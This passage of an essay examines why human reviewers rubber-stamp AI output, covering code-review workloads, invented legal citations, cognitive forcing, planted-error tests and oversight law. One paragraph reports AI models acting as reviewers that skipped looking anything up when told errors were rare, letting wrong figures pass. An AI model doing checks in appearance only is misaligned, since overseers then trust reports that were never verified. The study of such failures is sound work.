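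Attention explains what happened inside the car better than quotas do. Vasquez had strong reasons to look up, including her own safety and the risk of prosecution, but the threat of blame for a rare event may have little influence on an ordinary evening. Uber's choices still mattered, because a second operator, or a supervisor who watched the recordings, might have interrupted her habit of looking down before anyone died.

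### A company that set out to double its output

The best measurements of what happens when an employer pushes for more AI-assisted work come from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months. The total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

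| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares don't show how much the counts grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310. The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

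The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers did the same amount of careful reading while their workload grew. If they had mainly lost interest because the code was usually fine, we would expect each of them to comment on fewer changes. So these figures fit workload better than drifting attention, though they don't rule out a mixture. AI reviewers may have dealt with simple faults first, leaving people with less to say, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

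It is hard to tell whether the lost review did harm. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. If quality held up, a defender of the cost-benefit explanation could say that much of the old reviewing was not worth the effort.

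Chen and Stratton found that reviews grew longer and drew more comments after firms adopted AI agents. This finding may be compatible with the previous one, although the two seem to conflict. After the target came in, AI-written changes at He's company drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers may examine a smaller share of the work while looking at least as closely at what they do examine.

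### What reviewers say about the pressure

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly about pressure. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half of the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. Among people who had reviewed code before AI assistance, 47% said inadequate reviews had become more common and 19% said less common.

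Some of the pressure came from colleagues. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of authors in a rush. Another said they had to merge three changes a week. Only about 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and those with the heaviest workloads may have been more eager to complain, or too busy to reply.

The interviews also describe problems that more time would only partly solve. Reviewers used to read an experienced colleague's code less closely than a beginner's. Now they often can't tell whether the author has read the code, so one interviewee felt that every change had to be checked as closely as an intern's. In the cost-benefit rule, this means the reviewer has lost her best clue to *p*, the chance that the work is wrong. Some authors also submit code they can't explain and expect the reviewer to catch the errors. The author and the reviewer then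 each have a reason to think the other is checking the code.

Heavy workloads may reduce attention too. In the survey, 56% said code review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said "a switch flipped" and the patience to read line by line was gone. An employer who doubles the workload may therefore cause lapses that look like ordinary complacency.

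Reducing a reviewer's workload is also difficult. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up, though most thought it made their reviews better and faster. They may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that people who maintain projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more work overall after an AI reviewer was introduced. Contributors proposed many more changes in the first month, so making checking easier may lead people to submit more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 60.7% of survey respondents called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 25.9% who called them a major one.

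### More signatures, more sanctions

After a failure, a company can require an extra sign-off. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues after a series of outages. Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame. The value of such a rule depends on whether senior engineers get extra hours for the reviews. If they don't, the rule adds work for senior engineers, who were already the bottleneck at He's company.

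Software organisations disagree on whether a person should have to sign off on code. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines at OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which produces a free operating system, require human review of every change. They also note that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review. Anthropic's Claude Code team falls in between, aiming to have at most one person on most changes. Having no human review may be unwise for some software, but it avoids giving customers the false impression that somebody read the code.

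Blame falls more heavily on lawyers, because they are personally responsible for the filings they sign. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the brief had not read the decisions. The colleague who had used ChatGPT said he had not realised that it could make cases up.

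By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases of invented material in court filings, many from people without a lawyer. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would not be so many examples to cite.

That is a fair inference about the lawyers who were caught, but we don't know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many invented cases they found and deleted because they feared a sanction. If more lawyers use AI, the number of failures can rise even as each lawyer becomes more careful.

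The cases still weaken the idea that people will check whenever it is in their interest. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and almost always reveals whether the case exists, while citing an invented case can damage a lawyer's career. Some of these lawyers may have been overworked, but the lawyer in *Mata* thought there was no chance that a case was invented, so no penalty would have made checking seem worthwhile.

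### How far the pressure goes

Workload and company design are the best-supported explanations of how much gets examined at all. At He's company, the work doubled, but the amount of careful review each person did hardly grew. At Cigna, if the former employees are right, the process did not include looking at the file. Telling the reviewers to concentrate would not have made much difference in either case.

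These causes explain less when a person has enough time and evidence. The simulator students missed events that people with the same workload caught, and Qazi's physicians followed wrong advice even with twelve and a half minutes for each case. The cost-benefit explanation can account for some of the failures in experiments, where most volunteers have little to lose, but it fits Vasquez less well because she had a great deal to lose.

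Incentives clearly change how often people fail. Students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, and some bonuses changed how people used advice. But a reward can make people reject good advice, and offering one had little effect on the fact-checkers.

The effects of the causes of rubber-stamping multiply, so no single percentage of it can be assigned to each cause. Suppose the claims handler opens half of her files and notices 60% of the errors in those she opens. She catches 30% of all errors. If the insurer gives her time to open every file, she catches 60%. If it instead improves her attention so that she notices 90% of the errors in the files she opens, she catches 45%. With both changes, she catches 90%. More time therefore raises her catch rate by 30 percentage points if it comes first and by 45 if it comes second.

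### An experiment that could separate the causes

An insurer with 400 claims handlers could learn more than any of these studies found by randomly assigning 100 to each of four groups, with either 120 or 60 claims a day, and with or without a bonus for finding errors. Specialists would make 1% of the AI's recommendations wrong, record which ones the handlers caught, and correct the rest before any decision reached a customer. The bonus would have to shrink when a handler overturned a correct recommendation, because otherwise the insurer would again be rewarding handlers for disagreeing with the AI even when it was right.

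If the workplace explanation is right, the handlers with 60 claims will catch far more errors and will still do so six months later, while the bonus will make little difference at 120 claims. If the attention explanation is right, the advantage of the lighter workload will fade over the weeks. If the cost-benefit explanation is right, the bonus will raise detection even at 120 claims, and handlers will concentrate on the files where they expect mistakes. The insurer should pay the bonus only at the end, because news of each planted error would put everyone on alert. A fifth group working without AI would show how many of the same mistakes people make unaided.

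The insurer would also need to record which pages each handler opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows why, in an experiment with AI models as reviewers. When the researchers told the models that 3% of the drafts were faulty, although the real rate was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the real rate, they looked something up in every review. All 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews in which the model never looked at the line that exposed the error, and in all 20 reviews where the model did look at such a line, it made the correction. People are less consistent, so the insurer would have to compare the record with the errors caught to distinguish handlers who did not look from those who looked but missed the error.

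The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. At a rate of 1%, each group whose handlers review 60 claims a day would receive about 300 planted errors in a five-day week, enough to track changes over time. But handlers who receive that many errors may stay more alert than they would with a more accurate system. A rate of 0.1% would be more realistic, but the same group would receive only 30 a week, and the insurer would need 40 weeks to collect as many as it could in four weeks at 1%.

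## Which changes to the checking task help?

An employer can change how a checker works without changing the quota or bonuses, for example by changing what she sees first or by testing her with planted errors. If such changes are enough to make people catch a machine's errors, the employer's incentives matter less than the workplace explanation implies. But if they work only when the checker also gets more time, the incentives still matter, because someone has to pay for that time.

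### Deciding before the machine does

*Cognitive forcing* means making people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The insurer's claims handler, for example, would have to read the file and choose "pay" or "refuse" before the AI's recommendation appeared. Researchers also use the term more loosely, for any step that interrupts quick acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, and gives the example of doctors who must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

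Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions of the checking task in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI offered a suggestion and an explanation, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked that ingredient. In one version, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The three versions worked about equally well.

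| What participants had | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| The same, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI still did much better. Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing groups probably did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which offset their gains when it was wrong. That estimate is rough, but if it also held for an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would make people less accurate overall.

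Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from cognitive forcing, at least when they had to find both the right ingredient and the best substitute.

Even the mildest change, a 30-second wait on each of the handler's 120 daily claims, adds up to an hour a day. The insurer can lower her quota and pay for that hour, or keep the quota and leave her three and a half minutes per claim instead of four. Making her reach her own decision before seeing the AI's takes far longer, because she has to read the file, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. If that takes 20 minutes per claim, she can finish 24 claims a day. The insurer could require it for one claim in ten, chosen at random, and she would still finish about 86.

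Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. That fits the cost-benefit explanation and suggests employers should try to make checking easier before they try to make people think harder.

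### Heart sounds from a failing machine

A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested cognitive forcing on 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% (Neely 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

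Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Yet in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, their accuracy was 58%, so they disagreed with it more than half of the time. Many of them must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the system had failed. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a faulty AI might therefore hear nothing, even while they are correcting many of its errors.

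Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that the requirement does harm, but it does not support the idea that the requirement protects people from a failing AI.

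The difference from Buçinca's experiment may come from how well people could judge the answer without the AI. Someone looking carefully at a photograph of a meal has a fair chance of noticing an ingredient that the AI missed. Heart sounds are harder to judge, and in the last block the researchers deliberately made the audio and visual cues conflict. Forcing makes people use the competence they have, so it helps little when their own first judgement is unreliable. Physicians who had already committed to an answer may also have treated the AI's answer as confirmation when the two happened to agree.

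The experiment tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Real systems also seldom fail so completely, but a more gradual decline would probably be harder to notice.

### Who should go first

Other research has looked at the order in which the person and the AI give their opinions when the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before they gave their own. The others gave theirs first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise it after they saw the AI's. In both arrangements the AI then compared the two analyses and commented on where they agreed and disagreed.

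Doctors scored 75% with ordinary sources alone, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually gain. The trial therefore shows which order gives better answers with a good AI. It is not strong evidence against cognitive forcing, because it can't show which order helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

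The skin diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice misled laypeople but not physicians also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Columbia's biomedical informatics department reports that the nearly 800 participants, including the physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Together, the two studies suggest that people follow the AI's answer more when they see it first, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The heart-sound study doesn't fit this pattern, since the physicians who saw the AI's answer first did better even when it was always wrong.

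Everett's trial also showed a problem with letting the person go first. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can't help the doctor catch it. A hospital could avoid the copying by having the AI analyse each case before it receives the doctor's view, then hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

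Doctors who followed the instructions took 92 seconds longer per case, or about 15%, when they went first. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that would add half an hour. The hospital could make time for this by booking fewer patients. If it doesn't, the doctor will have to stay late or spend less time on each patient.

### A traffic light for each answer

A hospital can tell people which answers look doubtful instead of making them examine every answer equally. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

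Half of the physicians also received a *nudge*, a cue meant to influence their choice without restricting it. They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

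That average covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept right advice, or both. If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, it added about 15 points on the three with errors. A physician who became suspicious of everything would also do better on the cases with errors, but worse on the others. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong could easily hide that decline.

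Besides reminding people to be careful, the traffic light gives them new evidence about *p*, the chance that a particular answer is wrong, as the risk score did for radiologists in the Swedish screening trial. Both the attention and cost-benefit explanations predict that this will help, because physicians can use it to focus their limited checking where it is most likely to catch an error.

The light may work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. Researchers wrote the trial's errors, so other AI models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake because a case is misleading, the other three models may make the same one, and the light will be green. Physicians might then check less than they would with no light. To test this, researchers would need errors that the AI made on its own.

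A nudge takes very little of the physician's time unless the light is red or amber. The hospital pays for three more models to assess each answer, but this costs little compared with a doctor's time, and the price is falling. The nudge is therefore the easiest of these remedies for an employer to accept, though a red light is useful only if the physician has time to act on it.

### False bombs in real luggage

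Airports use *threat image projection* to keep screeners looking for weapons they almost never find. When a screener inspects a bag by X-ray, the machine occasionally adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb. If she presses a button to report it, the machine immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional, and she inspects the bag again without it. The machine also records when she misses one. When US airports began introducing the method in 2000, aviation officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

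False images counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare, and they give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The best recent evidence, however, is about how well the method measures detection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The machines put a false threat into 2.9% of the bags.

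The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the false images. But screeners who were better at spotting the false images were also better at catching the smuggled items. A screener whose detection rate on false images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

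These results show that planted errors can identify weak checkers, but not that the false images made anyone more attentive, because all of these screeners worked with them. Detection of the false images rose over the four years, but screeners may just have come to recognise them. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it isn't a false image may assume the bag is safe.

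A planted error must also look like a real one. X-ray machines that add fake threats to baggage images sometimes make a bomb appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report visible flaws of this kind in about one in six images. The effect on detection was small. Threats were easiest to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Without that flaw, the researchers estimated, screeners would miss 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%.

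European airports also require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of looking at X-rays. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found little reason for this limit. In a laboratory, screeners who worked for an hour without breaks detected threats as well as those who rested for ten minutes after every twenty. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners' detection rate fell over time only when they had many images to inspect per minute. This suggests that slowing the flow of work may help attention more than adding breaks, though screeners who tired easily may have chosen shorter sessions.

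### Planting errors in AI output

Neely proposes the same kind of test for people who review AI output. An organisation would plant known errors, measure how many its reviewers catch, and decide when the machine must defer to a person. So far, the published examples are mainly experiments, such as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. The company could not have learned from its users' approval rate how few of these commands people would stop.

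The airport data give a rough idea of how many planted errors an organisation would need to test its reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per screener gave a first indication of who was doing well or badly. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed more, and the strictest standard required 481 on average. If the insurer planted an error in 1% of claims, a handler with 120 claims a day would see 100 planted errors in about 83 working days. A department of 100 such handlers would see about 120 in a single day. The insurer could find out quickly whether its review process works, but it would need months to judge any one handler fairly.

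At a rate of 1%, planted errors take up about five minutes of each handler's day. Specialists also have to write plausible errors and make sure none reaches a customer. The insurer would have to pay for all of this, and it might learn that its safeguard doesn't work. An employer who keeps reviewers mainly so that someone can take the blame has no reason to run the test, so a regulator or a large customer may have to insist on it.

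Planting errors might also improve checking, because people respond to feedback. Participants in Dissanayake's programming experiment seemed to do so once they saw their results. But at 1% or 3%, errors would still be rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to apply. Reviewers might also learn to look for the kinds of error that specialists tend to plant. A programmer who has caught ten planted refund errors may still not think to test two bookings that meet at the same hour.

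### Problems that these changes leave in place

Most of these remedies assume the reviewer has evidence that could reveal the error. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors did not have the patients' records, so asking them to decide before seeing the system's answer would have produced guesses. Planted errors would have exposed the problem, but fixing it would have required giving the doctors access to the records.

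A traffic light also can't give doctors time or authority, because managers decide how many cases a doctor has to see and what happens when she objects. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* counts both among the conditions for effective oversight by doctors.

Reviewers also can't detect some errors by looking at one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues' framework for human oversight distinguishes a radiologist who corrects a single report from a designer who watches for a decline in the system's performance over many tasks. The heart-sound study likewise recommends monitoring by the organisation. The random rechecks that let the insurer estimate its error rate would also reveal such a decline. If the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a random sample of 50 claims should contain about 20 errors instead of five. At 20 minutes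 per claim, one specialist can recheck all 50 in about two days.

This kind of monitoring works where someone can establish the right answer at a reasonable cost. In medicine, the right answer may take months to emerge. The monitoring will also miss any error that the specialists make too. If the insurer wrongly refused a customer's claim before the specialists found the pattern, the monitoring helps that customer only if the insurer reopens the old files.

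The evidence so far doesn't show that a better interface can make up for a quota that is too high. Every experiment here on cognitive forcing or nudges gave participants time to respond to the change. None tested reviewers with four minutes per item and a target to meet, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain under those conditions. The insurer could test this by replacing the bonus with the traffic light in its experiment with 120 and 60 claims a day.

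## What laws on human oversight ask of organisations

An insurer that keeps its quota at 120 claims a day can still tell customers that a person approves every decision. A law could make that assurance meaningful by requiring the insurer to give the handler the time, competence, evidence and authority needed to check each decision. The main laws so far deal mostly with competence and authority. None sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

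### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a system's *provider*, which develops it, and its *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the current text, the provider of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

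Knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study from wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty of awareness is also hard to enforce. A regulator can confirm that the manual contains a warning, but not that a radiologist still has it in mind after hundreds of X-rays. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for placing this duty on providers, when much of the bias comes from working conditions that the deployer controls.

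The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time, but the EU AI Act does not mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital that gives a radiologist less than a minute per X-ray could therefore argue that it complies. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee an AI system effectively at that pace, but would have to win that argument case by case. Some organisations offer only an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

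The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because crews of two pilots looking at the same display made about as many errors as pilots flying alone.

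None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and compliance was proving costly. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also relaxed a separate duty to train staff, so that organisations must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

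The insurer's claims system may never fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.

### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the insurer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person consents, but they must then let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

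The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. If the insurer's AI refuses a claim by itself, the claimant can demand that a person review it. But if a handler presses a button first, the insurer can say that a person made the decision, and the claimant loses that right. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines. They wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

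The leading case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court records as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the bank a score that predicted how likely she was to repay. When OQ asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have the details. This is very close to what Davies calls an accountability sink.

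The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on a German court's statement that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the ruling applied even if bank employees took part in the decisions.

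The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it. But the court considered how strongly the score influenced the outcome, not whether anyone had examined the file. A careful loan officer with a very accurate score would also follow it almost always. A bank could try to avoid the ruling by telling staff to override a few scores each week without reading any more of the files. The case also involved two companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an insurer that both runs the AI and makes the decision. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

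### California's rules on evidence

California law is more specific about what the reviewer must look at. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may not let software refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may do that, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

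Cigna's doctors already signed the refusals, so a law that required only a signature would have changed nothing. If the former employees are right that the doctors never saw the patient's history, a duty to consider it would have greatly changed how they worked. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor who opens the full file for ten seconds might appear to comply.

Privacy regulations that California adopted in 2025 define human involvement more generally. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The definition does not address whether the reviewer has the time or motive to do this.

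### Green's objection

Ben Green, whose 2022 paper Doctorow summarised, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice. A third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

All three assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green argued that the evidence on deference contradicts this, so the policies fail to protect anyone. He also thought they do harm by making it easier for an agency to justify an algorithm it could not defend on its merits.

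In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges at sentencing to consider a secret commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court was concerned about the score's accuracy and fairness, but was reassured that judges would receive written warnings about its limits and keep their discretion. If judges still give the score too much weight, the court will have accepted a doubtful tool because of safeguards that don't make it safer.

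Some people can check some AI systems under some conditions. More than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube's X-ray experiment rejected the wrong advice both times, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial often overruled the AI. Green's evidence therefore does not show that people cannot check AI, but it is still a good reason not to write a law that takes their ability for granted.

His remedy is to require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first show that the algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. For the insurer, the equivalent would be to plant errors in a trial run, with handlers working at the intended pace, and give the results to a regulator before launch.

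The Swedish trial shows that hospitals can test how well people and AI work together before depending on them, and the sepsis program shows the risk of adopting a system without such a test. Green's proposal has two weaknesses. Reviewers may be more alert during a trial than a year later, so a single test is not enough. The proposal also requires evidence only about the new system. If the agency's existing officials make more mistakes than the algorithm would, people will suffer from those mistakes while the agency gathers evidence.

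### What imperfect review still provides

Defenders of oversight laws can accept Green's evidence and still want a person in the process, because even a reviewer who misses most errors can hear an appeal, explain a decision and answer for it. OQ's problem was that nobody would do any of these things.

Appeals are the best part of this reply. Suppose the claimant with the flooded kitchen writes to the insurer and points out the plumber's report on page 41. The person handling her complaint has one page to read and a good reason to expect an error. In the cost-benefit rule, a complaint raises both the chance that the decision is wrong and the chance that a check will find the error. So the same handler who rubber-stamped the refusal might correct it quickly on appeal. But this helps only people who complain, and Cigna expected about 5% of patients to do so.

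None of these benefits depends on someone pressing an approval button beforehand. A handler who never opened the file can't explain the refusal any better than the software can. The manager who set the quota could answer for the refusal instead, so that the handler doesn't become a moral crumple zone. Britain has had a rule of this kind for banks since 2016. Named senior managers are responsible for particular parts of the business, and regulators can penalise them if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there.

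The reply therefore supports rights of appeal and named managers more than routine approval. It does support routine involvement where people have real discretion, such as a judge passing sentence, because their job is then to do more than catch the machine's mistakes.

### Moving the burden to the organisation

*Liability* gives a company a financial reason to prevent errors and lets it decide how. At present, a wrong refusal can be profitable. Suppose each one saves the insurer $1,000, and one family in twenty appeals and gets paid. The insurer keeps an average of $950 per wrong refusal, so it would lose money by finding and correcting its own errors even if checking cost nothing.

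A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the errors that are never exposed. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a $5 check finds half of them, and one in twenty wrong refusals is exposed, checking becomes worthwhile for the insurer only when each exposed error costs it $30,000. If a regulator's audits exposed half of the wrong refusals, $3,000 would be enough. Audits and penalties therefore work best together. Legislators have been cautious about this approach. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Liability can also fall on the wrong person, as in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the test driver and not Uber.

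*Limits on cases per reviewer* deal with pace directly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* is the time that a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. For the claims handler, 120 files at 20 minutes each come to 2,400 minutes, and she has 480. She can properly review a fifth of them.

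The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices. Promoted examiners have fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These are experienced professionals doing their ordinary jobs, and one might expect their work to improve after a promotion.

Naito also shows why hiring may not be enough. If reviewers' time is fixed at *s* times the initial load, and the load grows at a yearly rate *g*, they run out of time after ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*) years. If they start with twice the time they need and the load grows by 30% a year, they last 2.6 years. Doubling the staff adds only another 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate to 15% gives the original staff about five years in total. Naito therefore proposes capping the work that enters review and making the excess wait. The calculation assumes that reviewers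 don't speed up as fast as the load grows, though better automatic checks might let them. Naito intends the cap for places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. Waiting also has drawbacks, particularly for a patient who needs treatment.

A legal limit on caseloads might cost the insurer less than it appears to, because people could examine only the claims the AI recommends refusing. If they examined every claim, a limit of 24 a day per handler would require five handlers for every one the insurer has now. But if only a tenth of the recommendations were refusals, the 12 among 120 claims would take one handler four hours. The insurer could pay the other claims automatically, since it bears most of the loss from paying one by mistake. California's health insurance law similarly requires a clinician for refusals but not for approvals. The state also already limits caseloads in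 intensive care, where a nurse may have no more than two patients at a time.

Published override rates would have helped the court in OQ's case, but on their own they are a poor measure of whether reviewers are checking, because a company can raise the rate by overriding at random. The number of cases per reviewer is harder to disguise. If Cigna had had to publish it, outsiders could have asked about the doctor who refused 121,000 claims in two months without the internal documents that ProPublica saw. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be more informative still.

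*Collective bargaining* gives a say to the people who know how the quota affects their work. The AI Act only requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system. But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a provision that allows countries to adopt laws that protect workers better and unions to negotiate better terms. In Germany, elected works councils already have a say over technology that monitors employees' performance. In the United States, Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement in 2023 that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

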